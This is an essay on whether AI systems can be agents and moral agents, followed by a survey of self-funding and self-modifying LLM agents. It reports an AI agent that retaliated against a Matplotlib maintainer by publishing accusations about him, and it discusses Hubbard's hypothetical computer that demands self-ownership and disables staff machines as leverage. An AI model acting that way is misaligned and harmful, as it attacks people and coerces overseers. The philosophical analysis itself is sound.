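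Behaviour can settle some of these cases. If the robot gets the chance to cover its sensor with tape and takes it, it probably wanted the reading. If no situation could separate the two interpretations, both always imply the same action, so the robot has no obvious reason to be paralysed. A critic could still insist that the robot's desires don't really mean anything, but that is a different objection from saying it can't choose.

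Other critics think these tests count too many things as agents. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* recommends a narrower definition, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". This fits ordinary speech well, since we would say that selling the irrigation program was up to its developers but not that running was up to the sprinklers. But the phrase isn't very useful as a test, because anyone who doubts that the program chose to let the crops die will also doubt that the choice was up to the program. List would say that his second and third conditions spell out what the phrase means.

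### Dung's agency profile

A thermostat and a surgeon may both be agents if agency comes in degrees. Agency may also come in several kinds. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes a system by its position on five dimensions, which together make up its agency profile.

A system is goal-directed in a minimal sense if it seeks or maintains certain states in many different situations, so that people can usefully ascribe goals to it. A pocket calculator is not goal-directed even in this sense. A higher form of goal-directedness requires the system to represent the value of an outcome separately from the actions that lead to it. Psychologists test for this in animals by making a reward less attractive. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food then starts to make it ill, the rat will soon press less if it uses the value of the outcome, but will keep pressing if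 it acts from habit.

Dung's second dimension, autonomy, is close to independence. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting without being prompted, and highly autonomous if it also relies more on what it learns than on what its designer put in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A chatbot that only gives advice to a person has none, and a character in a video game has only a little because its world is virtual. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, also has little efficacy but is an agent in every other respect.

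Planning requires a learned grasp of means and ends, and a system scores higher on it the further ahead it can plan. The last dimension, intentionality, is the ability to act for reasons. Dung holds that a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition.

The scores below apply Dung's criteria to four systems that he doesn't score himself. A score of 0 means none, 1 means a minimal level and 2 means a high level. For intentionality, 1 means having beliefs and 2 means also being able to reflect on reasons.

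| | Thermostat | Wolf | Company | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Planning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Intentionality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 2 |

The company's scores assume that its staff are part of it. If they are counted separately, the company can't do even simple tasks itself, and its efficacy score falls to 0. The LLM agent in the table works through software tools while a person monitors it, and its parameters stay fixed. Its score for intentionality is the least certain. It can write out its reasons, criticise them and change its plan, but the reasons it writes may not be the ones that guide what it does.

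Dung allows people to say that system A has more agency than system B only if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one:

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every dimension i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for some i

By this rule, a wolf has more agency than a thermostat. The rule doesn't rank the wolf against the LLM agent, which is sensible, because the LLM agent plans further ahead and the wolf is better at looking after itself. It also doesn't give the LLM agent more agency than the thermostat, which is much stranger. The thermostat scores higher on efficacy because it heats the room directly, with nobody supervising. Dung's definition of efficacy covers how much help a system needs, but not how many different things it can do. A measure that included this range would probably put the LLM agent ahead.

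### Three kinds of agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore describe three levels of agency, all of which an ordinary adult reaches. Basic agency, the only level a wolf reaches, is the capacity to pursue goals while responding to one's surroundings. Autonomous agency adds the abilities to set one's own goals, make genuine choices and reflect critically on one's values. Moral agency, on the standard view they discuss, requires rational deliberation and a grasp of moral requirements.

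Formosa and colleagues' requirement of genuine choice is stricter than List's. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has alternatives, and his intentions control which he takes, so he would meet List's conditions. Formosa and colleagues would deny that he is fully autonomous, because his options are too poor for him to direct his life. He could still be a moral agent, for instance if a second man fell into the pit and the first refused to share the water.

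The two accounts disagree most about present AI. Dung thinks that many current systems have at least minimal goals. Formosa and colleagues deny them even basic agency, because these systems have objectives fixed by their designers and can't adapt to new situations as a bacterium does. The objection about adaptation is weaker for LLM agents than for the chatbots of a few years ago, since an agent with memory and tools can try something, see it fail and try something else. The objection about fixed objectives would also exclude the bacterium, because evolution fixed its objectives. If the bacterium still has a stronger claim to agency than the machine, this must be because it maintains itself, as the enactivists say. Dung deliberately leaves a system's origin out of the account, so a goal counts equally whether it came from evolution or an engineer.

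Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed values imposed on them. The comparison supports their claim that such systems lack autonomy. But those people are agents, and others usually hold them responsible for at least some of what they do, so the comparison doesn't support denying AI systems basic agency.

### One threshold or several

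Researchers who treat agency as a matter of degree don't agree on what to measure. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), from which Dung takes efficacy and planning, lists four characteristics, including underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. *Agency from a causal perspective* discusses eight dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades systems partly by the complexity of their goals. Finding a life partner, for example, is harder than turning off a light. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that ranking systems on a single series of levels oversimplifies autonomy, because autonomy has several dimensions.

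Some of these measures conflict. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence from a model's internal activity, so that regulators can set limits on each. By their first measure, a system has more agency the more firmly it keeps its preferences. Formosa and colleagues hold that an autonomous agent must be able to revise its values, so a system that could never change its preferences would not be fully autonomous. The difference makes sense because regulators worry about machines that nobody can persuade to change their plans, while philosophers of autonomy want to know whether a machine's plans are its own.

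Thresholds can be set for things that come in degrees. People become drunk gradually, but the law still sets a blood alcohol limit for drivers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Chiappetta and Mahari, whose test scores a system's purpose, foresight and other signs of intention. For purpose, a system scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and 4 if it sustains its own goals across different contexts. Each level is meant to be a threshold for managing risk. The moth program would probably score 4 for purpose, and a regulator would be right to watch it closely.

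A high total on these scales is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral agency, so a threshold for moral agency would have to be different. Someone with locked-in syndrome who spells out a malicious lie with their eyes has done wrong, despite scoring almost nothing for efficacy. The moth program could score highly on every dimension of Dung's profile, even intentionality, by reflecting carefully on reasons that were all about moths. List would say that it still lacked moral cognition, and some philosophers think a moral agent must also be conscious and able to answer for what it does.

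## Whether a moral agent must be conscious and able to answer for its acts

Suppose the moth program writes to the families who lost their income. It explains that it needed the computing time, admits it foresaw their losses and says it is sorry. A person who wrote that letter would be answering for what they had done. Some philosophers think the program's letter would be no more an apology than a recorded "sorry for the delay" at a railway station, because a moral agent must be conscious and the letter can't show that the program is.

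### Johnson's missing intention

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, takes five conditions from the philosophy of action. An agent must have mental states such as beliefs and desires. It must do something outwardly, its mental states must cause the outward event, the event must have an effect, and the effect must fall on a patient. Johnson thinks computers meet the last four conditions without much difficulty. The moth program's internal states made it close the valves, the crops died, and the families suffered for it. Her objection concerns the first condition, because the mental states must include an "intending to act":

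1. A moral agent must have mental states that cause its behaviour, including an intending to act.
2. Intendings to act arise from an agent's freedom.
3. Once people have made and deployed a computer system, it behaves from necessity.
4. So a computer system has no intendings to act and is not a moral agent.

The third premise is hard to assess because "necessity" could mean two things. If it means only that earlier causes determine what the computer does, the same may be true of people, who still intend things. If it means that the computer doesn't act for reasons, the premise needs evidence about how particular machines work, and List's conditions for free will are meant to organise that evidence. Johnson herself grants that a computer's internal states are "rationally directed" at producing its behaviour, which is already a step towards having reasons.

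Johnson doesn't think computers are morally neutral. She calls them moral entities because people design them for a purpose, just as somebody designs a landmine to maim, whereas a boulder that kills a walker has no purpose. When someone acts with a machine, she wants people to evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. This works well for the two years the program spent irrigating, but less well for its catalogue of moths, which no designer or user wanted. Johnson would reply that even very independent computers will remain products of human decisions, but that doesn't obviously stop them from making their own.

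### Himma's requirement of consciousness

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, begins with the difference between doing something and merely undergoing it. A tree grows leaves, but growing them is not an act. Dogs and people both act, and only people can deliberate about reasons. As Semler (2025) reports, Himma also holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, which gives the following argument:

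1. A moral agent must be able to deliberate about reasons and understand what morality asks of it.
2. Nothing can deliberate or understand unless it is conscious.
3. So a moral agent must be conscious.

A being is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that being. Most people would accept the first premise, but the second is much more controversial. People often work things out without being aware of it, as when someone wakes up certain that they must return some money. Himma could answer that such a person's unconscious thinking counts as deliberation only because the person is conscious at other times.

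Suppose an unconscious machine holds its fire because shooting a wounded soldier would wrong him. It might not know what the soldier's pain is like, but people born unable to feel pain don't know this either, and they can still understand that it is wrong to hurt someone. Their case shows that moral understanding doesn't depend on having felt the particular harm in question. It doesn't show that a being with no experiences at all could understand morality, because these people do have other experiences, such as fear and grief.

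Semler also lists sceptics who go further than Himma and think that even having thoughts about something requires experience. According to *Artificial Persons*, Semler argued in 2024 that the core capacities for moral agency don't require consciousness. If Himma is right, whether anyone can blame the moth program depends on whether it is conscious, and there is no agreed way to find out.

### Whether a language model can commit itself

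Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models in particular can't be morally responsible. The argument relies on intentionality, a philosopher's term for the way a thought is about something, which has little to do with doing things on purpose. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to them, and if there is no dog, they are mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer has only derived intentionality. When it shows 22°C, it seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but nobody would call it mistaken.

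Keshet's argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

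The conclusion follows without the third premise, which mainly explains why Keshet also denies that models have free will. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise.

Keshet defends it partly by describing how a model produces text. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours high scores. Suppose the program's letter has reached "I am" and only two words can follow, "sorry" with a score of 2 and "busy" with a score of 1. The probability of "sorry" is 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. A random draw then picks the word, so the same program could write "sorry" one day and "busy" the next. Keshet says this variation isn't choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result.

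That is right, but randomness can't be the main problem. Engineers can switch it off so that the model always picks the highest-scoring word, and Keshet would still deny that the model was committed to what it wrote. So the argument must rest on some other feature of how models compute, or on something they lack.

The other features Keshet mentions don't separate models from brains. A full description of a brain as cells that turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, with some noise, wouldn't include commitments either. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so a purely mechanical description of a system can't show that its states mean nothing to it. The same problem affects the philosopher John Searle's argument, which Keshet also uses, that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Searle imagined a man who answers questions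 in Chinese by following a rulebook and doesn't understand a word. But the man's lack of understanding doesn't show that the whole system lacks it, since no single neuron understands Chinese even in the brain of someone who does.

Keshet adds that training rewards a model for predicting text, not for grasping meaning or truth. Natural selection didn't reward grasping the truth for its own sake either; it favoured animals that left offspring, and some of them ended up with beliefs. Keshet's description also leaves out much of how developers now train models. Keshet says that training uses human text and no sampling, but *Artificial Persons* points to large gains from later reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own output.

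Another possible difference is contact with the world. A model trained only on text learns "dog" through other words. Keshet replies that models that also process images and sound often neglect those inputs and invent details. These models still have some contact with the world, even if it is poor. More contact wouldn't be enough, since a thermometer responds reliably to the temperature of the room and its reading still means nothing to it. Keshet also offers no test of intrinsic intentionality that a brain would pass and a model would fail.

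The objection that models lack commitments is stronger. Keshet notes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A barrister also argues both sides in different cases, but she has views of her own that she can be held to outside court, while a chatbot that forgets each conversation cannot retain such views.

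An LLM agent with lasting memory might do better. Researchers could test this by letting the agent promise to water a field, then offering it more profitable work and seeing whether it treated the promise as a reason to refuse. If it broke the promise, they could see whether it admitted this without prompting. They would also need to look inside the model, since its written reasons may not be its real ones. *Artificial Persons* cites research that changes a model's internal representations to find out which ones affect its conclusions. If altering the representation of the promise changed what the agent did, the promise would be helping to determine its actions. Keshet could still say that the promise meant nothing to the agent, but would then have to explain what more it means to a person.

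### Blame and punishment without suffering

Even a machine that kept its promises might be unable to answer for breaking one. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an article that also appeared in The Gradient, explains why Sparrow thought nobody would be responsible. The programmers may have taken every reasonable care and warned of the risk, and the commander's orders didn't determine the target. That leaves the aircraft:

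1. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of blame, and so of punishment.
2. Punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer, in a way that would be a serious wrong if they were innocent.
3. Confining or destroying a machine would frustrate its desires, but it wouldn't make the machine suffer in this way.
4. So the machine is not morally responsible.

Sparrow added that if engineers built a machine that could suffer like this, sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, which was to avoid risking beings that matter morally.

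Cogley replies that a robot could deserve blame without being able to suffer. Human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors, because other people's criticism makes us revise how we see what we did. A robot could have "machine guilt" if it could represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and if this changed how it judged similar actions in future. We blame people to mark an action as wrong and to ask them to acknowledge this, and we could blame such a robot for the same reasons. Cogley concedes that a response that doesn't harm the robot may not strictly be punishment, and calls it "punishment*" instead. It could still express condemnation, restore trust and teach the robot and others not to repeat the act.

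Machine guilt as Cogley describes it may be too easy to have. A spam filter also registers its errors, measures their size and adjusts itself, but nobody thinks it is answering for them. Cogley would say that the filter doesn't represent its errors as moral wrongs. The filter also can't dispute an accusation, whereas a soldier accused of shooting prisoners might reply, correctly, that the prisoners had reached for rifles. A robot that changed its judgments whenever anyone criticised it would be easy to correct, but it would also accept blame for things it was right to do. To be answerable, it would have to tell fair criticism from unfair.

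Whether suffering matters depends on what punishment is for. If its purpose is to prevent crime or to teach, pain is only a means, and a robot that learns without it is an improvement. Retributivists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so for them punishment without suffering would not serve its purpose. They could still accept that the robot deserved blame if they dropped the assumption that anyone who deserves blame also deserves to suffer.

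Cogley expects military robots to be responsible only within the field engineers trained them for, and not to be full moral agents. People already treat children somewhat like this. Parents blame a six-year-old for hitting his sister, but not for wasting money, which he doesn't understand.

### Apology and repair

In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), an opinion article in Undark, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi discusses an AI agent that offered code to Matplotlib, a software library maintained by volunteers. When one of them, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice. Schiavi argues that after a wrong like this, an AI agent can give reasons and simulate regret, but can't truly bear a sanction, repair the damage, apologise or ask forgiveness. In medicine, even a justified decision can leave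 doctors with a "moral residue", a lasting sense of responsibility. Schiavi thinks a person always has to carry this for an AI agent.

These abilities differ, and an agent could carry out some kinds of repair. It could take the article down, publish a correction and write to everyone who had linked to it. The moth program could pay the families out of its translation earnings, and a court could fine it. This is the best use so far for the requirement that a machine support itself, because a program with its own income has money it can lose or give to others. But an insurance fund can also compensate people without being a moral agent.

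Someone who apologises accepts that they did wrong and undertakes to act differently. A program that would do the same thing next week therefore hasn't apologised, even if it writes a moving letter. Whether a program can apologise thus depends on whether it can commit itself. But blame can't require the opportunity to apologise, because a bomber who dies in the explosion is still to blame, despite being unable to apologise or repair anything.

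Schiavi also opposes giving AI systems legal personhood, because it would let people say "It wasn't me" and blame the agent. Like Ferreira's mandates, his alternative requires a named person to authorise each agent, be able to stop it and remain answerable for it. That seems sensible for present systems. In the Matplotlib case, the person who ran the agent contacted Shambaugh only anonymously, and so avoided answering for it even though no law made the agent a person. The proposal would work equally well if the agent were partly to blame, since two parties can be to blame for the same harm.

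### Agents that feel nothing

A being could be conscious and have no feelings. Mogensen imagines Artemis, who might be a robot and never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. She guides her behaviour by rational reflection, judges fairly accurately what is worth doing, and knows enough about the world, and nobody implanted her values in the wrong way. Mogensen argues that she is autonomous because none of this requires emotion.

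A machine without feelings could act for reasons if it could judge some things to be worth doing and if, as Mogensen thinks, such a judgment is enough. Mogensen discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't enjoy it or think that any good will come of it; he is simply disposed to do it. The disposition helps to explain his behaviour without making it sensible. The moth program may have only a disposition of this kind. Quinn thought the man lacked a belief that he was doing something good. Others think he lacked a feeling, and they might doubt that a being without feelings could have reasons to do anything. Mogensen thinks either the belief or the feeling would be enough.

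Mogensen uses Artemis to argue about moral patients. The philosopher David Chalmers calls conscious beings that have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings "Vulcans". Killing any number of them to give a hamster a berry would seem monstrous, although on Mogensen's view nothing can be good or bad for them. Mogensen explains this by saying that their autonomy demands respect. This would also explain why killing a depressed person seems as wrong as killing a happy one.

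The example is also relevant to moral agency. If Artemis had run the irrigation, judged that she owed it to the families to keep the water on, and turned it off anyway, her lack of feeling would be a poor excuse. It might have made their distress harder for her to imagine than for most people, but she had reached the right conclusion without imagining it.

None of this shows that an unconscious machine could be autonomous, and Mogensen takes seriously the view that it couldn't. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can reliably guess whether something is there. Their guesses don't seem to be justified beliefs, perhaps because no experience supports them. If justified belief needs experience, a machine without experience could detect a pedestrian but couldn't rationally believe she was there. Someone might reply that a patient who learned how often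 the guesses were right would have good reason to trust them, and that a machine could keep such a record too. But Mogensen suspects that every justification begins with some conscious state, in which case a record would help only an already conscious being.

### Rawls's two moral powers

*Artificial Persons* argues that a machine with no experiences could be a person in Rawls's political sense. For Rawls, a person needs two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Understanding and applying principles are cognitive abilities, and a machine could revise its idea of a good life by changing a stable description of its values and attachments.

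Acting from a principle is harder to account for, because a selfish citizen, like Kant's merchant, can obey fair rules for as long as they are convenient. *Artificial Persons* holds that Rawls was worried about reliability rather than feeling, and that a citizen with a sense of justice would keep to the rules even when breaking them would be to their advantage. Researchers could test this more easily in a machine than in a person, by putting the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another and checking whether it stayed fair in both.

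Reliability alone can't make a machine a moral agent. A car with a speed limiter never breaks the speed limit, but it has no respect for the law. *Artificial Persons* lists software that intercepts forbidden actions among the mechanisms that could make a machine reliable, and such software might work just like the limiter. A machine acts from a principle of fairness only if it refrains from an act because of its own judgment that the act would be unfair. The proposal to check a model's internals for whether its principles cause its behaviour is therefore more promising than testing its behaviour alone.

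*Artificial Persons* doesn't claim that any present system has the two powers, and says developers would probably have to build them in deliberately. A person also has to persist over time. A language model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably have experiences, but it is much less clear that anything could be a person for only a few minutes.

Rawls designed his account for citizens who disagree about religion and the mind, so he avoids claims about what persons really are. This makes it easier for a machine to qualify as a person, but citizens with good political reasons to treat it as one might still disagree about whether it truly deserved blame.

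### A computer that bargains for electricity

Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposes a legal test that is easier to pass. Hubbard imagines university staff turning on their computers to find a message from the university's computer system, saying that it is now a person and refuses to be a slave. The system offers them 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. Until they agree, their desktop computers will work only when disconnected from the internet.

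Hubbard would give such a system a legal right to own itself if its behaviour showed three capacities:

1. It can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication.
2. It has a sense of itself and cares about achieving a plan for its life.
3. It can live in a community with other persons, on the basis of at least mutual self-interest.

The second capacity does require some feeling, because Hubbard says a machine must care about its survival and about some purpose beyond survival. The purpose can be modest. Rawls described a man whose great pleasure is counting blades of grass, and Hubbard thinks a machine with a similar pleasure would qualify.

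Hubbard answers the objection that a machine would only be simulating concern by pointing out that aeroplanes really fly, although not as birds do. Hubbard also thinks that, since people infer one another's feelings from behaviour, it is arbitrary not to do the same with machines. The comparison with flight is the less convincing argument, because anyone can see whether a plane is in the air, but the two sides dispute whether a machine cares about its plans.

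The third capacity is much weaker than Rawls's sense of justice. Hubbard's computer has to understand what people want and keep agreements that benefit both sides, but it needn't care about anyone. It could pass the test and still be like the selfish citizen who obeys the rules only while they benefit him. Hubbard accepts this, partly because nations already deal with one another this way, and partly because machines might develop a sense of justice only if people first treated them as persons. The test is for legal personhood, and Hubbard says moral personhood has different and in some ways stricter requirements.

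Hubbard doesn't count it against the university's computer that it doesn't supply its own energy, since it can bargain for electricity by offering work, as most people do. But Hubbard would hold a machine person responsible for what it does after choosing to change its own program, and compares it to someone who chooses to get drunk. If the moth program had been a person before it rewrote itself, it couldn't escape liability on the grounds that its new code gave it no interest in crops.

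## How far existing machines program, fund and direct themselves

The moth program is invented, but engineers have built machines that partly meet each of the three conditions. Some robots feed themselves, some programs rewrite their own code, and some systems pick their own tasks. Since early 2026, a few projects have tried to combine all three abilities in LLM agents that have to pay for their own computing. Accounts of these agents come from researchers, promoters, journalists and sometimes the agents themselves, and they sometimes conflict.

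### Robots that feed themselves

In the 2000s, researchers in Bristol built a series of small robots called EcoBots, which ran on microbial fuel cells. EcoBot-II crawled using electricity from bacteria that digested dead flies, but a person had to put the flies in. EcoBot-III, from 2010, collected liquid food and water that the researchers had stocked in its arena, expelled the waste and kept going for up to a week. The food powered the robot but didn't rebuild any of its parts, so this was refuelling rather than self-production.

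The Mars rover Opportunity ran for more than fourteen years on solar power, which nobody had to supply, until a dust storm blocked the light. Throughout that time, people on Earth wrote its software and decided where it should go. A machine can therefore come close to meeting the energy condition while hardly programming or directing itself at all.

### Software that has to earn its keep

A program gets its electricity through somebody's payments for servers and for the use of a language model, so for software the energy condition becomes a question of money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse what it would take for an AI system to pay its own way. They describe four levels:

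1. The agent uses tools, but people supply its accounts, computing and money.
2. It earns enough to cover its costs, but shutting down its one host would stop it.
3. It can continue when one copy of it stops.
4. It also adapts its strategies and code as conditions change.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its running costs. These include failed attempts as well as computing, tools and transaction fees, so a single sale is little evidence that an agent has reached this level.

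Qu and colleagues cite studies in which agents did tasks worth more than the cost of doing them. But the agents in those studies mostly worked on one isolated task at a time, and an agent in business also has to find and keep customers. Qu and colleagues call this an evidence gap. They think self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, and don't present any existing system as one.

Their analysis also assumes that developers set the agent's top-level goals and that the agent doesn't rewrite them. An agent could therefore reach the fourth level and still be only weakly autonomous in Yamada's sense.

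### The Conway automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, which its creator Sigil Wen announced in February 2026, is a free template for an agent of this sort. Whoever starts an automaton writes its first instruction. The agent then looks for paid work, switches to a cheaper language model as its money runs down, and stops when its balance reaches zero. It can edit its own code while it runs, except for some protected files, and the person who started it can inspect every change. As designed, it partly meets all three conditions, and the project describes it as the first AI that can "earn its own existence".

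Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, points out that the components already existed and that Conway's contribution was to connect them around the rule that an agent must earn money or stop running. Christopher considers it unproven that the project's computing service would work at any meaningful scale. He also reports an objection from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI.

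The early numbers measure interest rather than income. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC carried a report of more than 18,000 registered agents within days, but registration shows only that somebody started an agent. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said that thousands were running. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his own credit cards. He wouldn't have needed the cards if the agents had been covering their costs. Wen was vague about which strategies made money, saying that a successful agent, like a successful trader, wouldn't advertise its method. That may be true, but there is still no evidence that any automaton broke even.

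### What became of other agents that had to earn

Most records of other agents under similar rules describe agents that have ended. build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 of them, some of which ended because their deposit ran out and some because their user stopped them. The page leaves out survivors, so it can't be used to work out a survival rate. In *Network Post-Mortem*, thoth (2026), itself an agent, describes the collapse of a small network of agents. Of the five agents it lists, thoth was the only one it could confirm was still running. It attributes the collapse to dependence on operators, who pay for the computing and can lose interest.

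iLands, a commercial network of agents, is much larger. Smith (2026) reproduces a statement by its founder, Kaixin Tang, that more than 27,000 agents lived there in September 2026 and only 173 had run out of money. An agent that does run out enters a "Deep Rest" from which it can recover. The low number of failures says little about earnings, though. A new agent starts with credit worth between $3 and $10 and spends about 23 cents a day on average, so it can last between 13 and 43 days without earning anything. Tang also says that the company covers much of the cost.

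By 23 October, iLands was reporting 77,508 active agents. Its home page features one that licensed two songs for $100 and another that got the first paying reader for its novel. The company chose these examples, and they don't show what a typical agent earns. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the magazine Futurism received more than a dozen emails from iLands agents in six weeks, most of them asking for paid work. One agent, Yun, wrote that its listing had received no orders in 26 days.

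Some people who pay AI agents for work are paying for the novelty. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes commissioning an essay after seeing a philosopher's post about an email from an agent that needed money. A human freelancer who wrote equally well might not have got the job. If demand comes mainly from curiosity, the agents' income could fall as they become more common.

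Agents have also struggled when people gave them a business to run. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent called Saul that had a working phone app, a bank account, unlimited use of its language model and 24 hours to grow the business. The app went from 61 users to 66, but it brought in no new revenue, and cash fell from $350 to $250.50. The agents of AI Village, a long-running public experiment, did somewhat better in 2025, when they made $200 selling their own merchandise.

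The wider market is small too. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* valued 30 days of use of 96,056 agent services at $74,931 in early December 2026, or about 78 cents each. It estimated this by multiplying the number of calls by the list price, not by counting money received. Many of these services are probably ordinary tools that a person owns, so the figure describes the market that self-funding agents are trying to enter, not what those agents earn.

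*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) tested self-funding server software on a replica of a payment network and a market for servers. The customers were simulated, so the software didn't have to find real ones. Such a test can show that the software handles its money correctly, but not that anybody wants what the software sells.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

There is much better evidence for self-programming. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that improves its own code:

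1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent studies its own failures and edits its own program.
3. The system tests the new version on programming problems.
4. If the new version still works, it joins the archive, where it may become the parent of later versions.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent didn't change, so all of the gain came from changes to the surrounding program, such as better tools for editing files.

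Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues let a model change its own parameters. The model read a passage, wrote study notes on it, and then trained on the notes. It could then correctly answer 47% of questions about the passages without rereading them, compared with about 33% when it trained on the passages alone. The researchers had trained it to write useful notes by rewarding those that led to better answers.

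So machines can program themselves, and sometimes they improve by doing it. In both experiments, however, the researchers decided what counted as improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could rewrite its tools, but the researchers chose software repair as its task.

AI companies now use agents in a larger version of this process. *Research acceleration* (Willison, 2026) discusses OpenAI's account of how coding agents have changed its researchers' daily work. Agents there help to develop later models, but this is not quite self-programming, because a model that helps to build its successor does not change its own parameters, and the company decides what to train and whether to use the result.

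### Where the tasks come from

Some systems also generate their own tasks. Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Martela discussed, uses a language model to choose what to attempt next, such as making a stone pickaxe. But these tasks serve an overall aim that its designers gave the model, which was to discover as many diverse things as possible.

In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues built in 2025, the standard for choosing tasks is a formula. A language model writes programming puzzles for itself and then tries to solve them, while a separate program checks the answers. Let p be the share of its attempts that succeed. The reward for having written a puzzle is

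1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1.

If the model solves a puzzle in two attempts out of eight, it receives a reward of 0.75 for setting it. A puzzle it solves seven times out of eight earns only 0.125, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. The model therefore learns to set puzzles that are hard but not impossible. Its average score on tests of mathematics and coding rose by about ten points without any puzzles written by people.

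That preference resembles people's taste in puzzles, since most adults are bored by noughts and crosses. The model chose every task, but Zhao and colleagues wrote the formula it used to choose them, and it had no way to adopt a different standard, such as how funny a puzzle was.

An agent with no formula or assigned task to follow may still get its preferences from its training. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) reports on an MIT study of an agent called Eko. Left to itself on the island in runs of about 30 hours, Eko invented games, built temples, drew mandalas and spelled out its name in blocks. But language models learn from human writing, which contains many temples and castaways. Researchers could test how much this matters by putting differently trained models on the same island. Training would be the likelier source if each model built something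 different, but if they all built temples, something about the island might explain it.

Coming from training wouldn't by itself disqualify Eko's taste for temples, just as coming from an upbringing wouldn't disqualify a person's taste. We would learn more by seeing whether Eko could lose interest in temples for a reason.

### OpenLife

OpenLife combines all three conditions in a real environment. For about twelve weeks from late March 2026, Masumori and colleagues ran six LLM agents on the open internet without assigning them tasks. Each agent paid from its budget for every use of its language model, and a timer woke it at intervals. The model kept no memory between sessions, so each agent began by reading files it had written in earlier sessions about who it was and how it should act. It could rewrite those files and, eventually, change how often it woke.

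Each agent started with $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers gave them $15 a day. On day 85 an agent called sami sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, enough to keep it running for eight hours. This was the first income any agent had earned outside the tasks the researchers set.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons why the agents failed to earn money. Websites assume that their users are human and often shut agents out, and the agents weren't good enough at sustained, self-directed work. A language model that could solve a problem well when given one was markedly worse at finding the problems it needed to solve to stay in operation. This matters for the third condition because choosing one's own goals well is evidently a different skill from achieving goals set by others.

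The agents' own accounts need checking. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on sami's blog, reports $50 from building a bot for a client, which may be consistent with the paper if the researchers arranged the job. The spending is harder to reconcile with the paper, whose numbers imply total funding of about $1,140 by day 79. The post's figure is exactly 79 days at $30, but *What $15 a Day Buys You*, which sami posted three weeks earlier, gives the daily budget as $15. The $2,370 therefore appears to have been calculated from a wrong daily rate, not taken from a record of spending. The earlier post also explains that an agent that overspends stops until the next morning.

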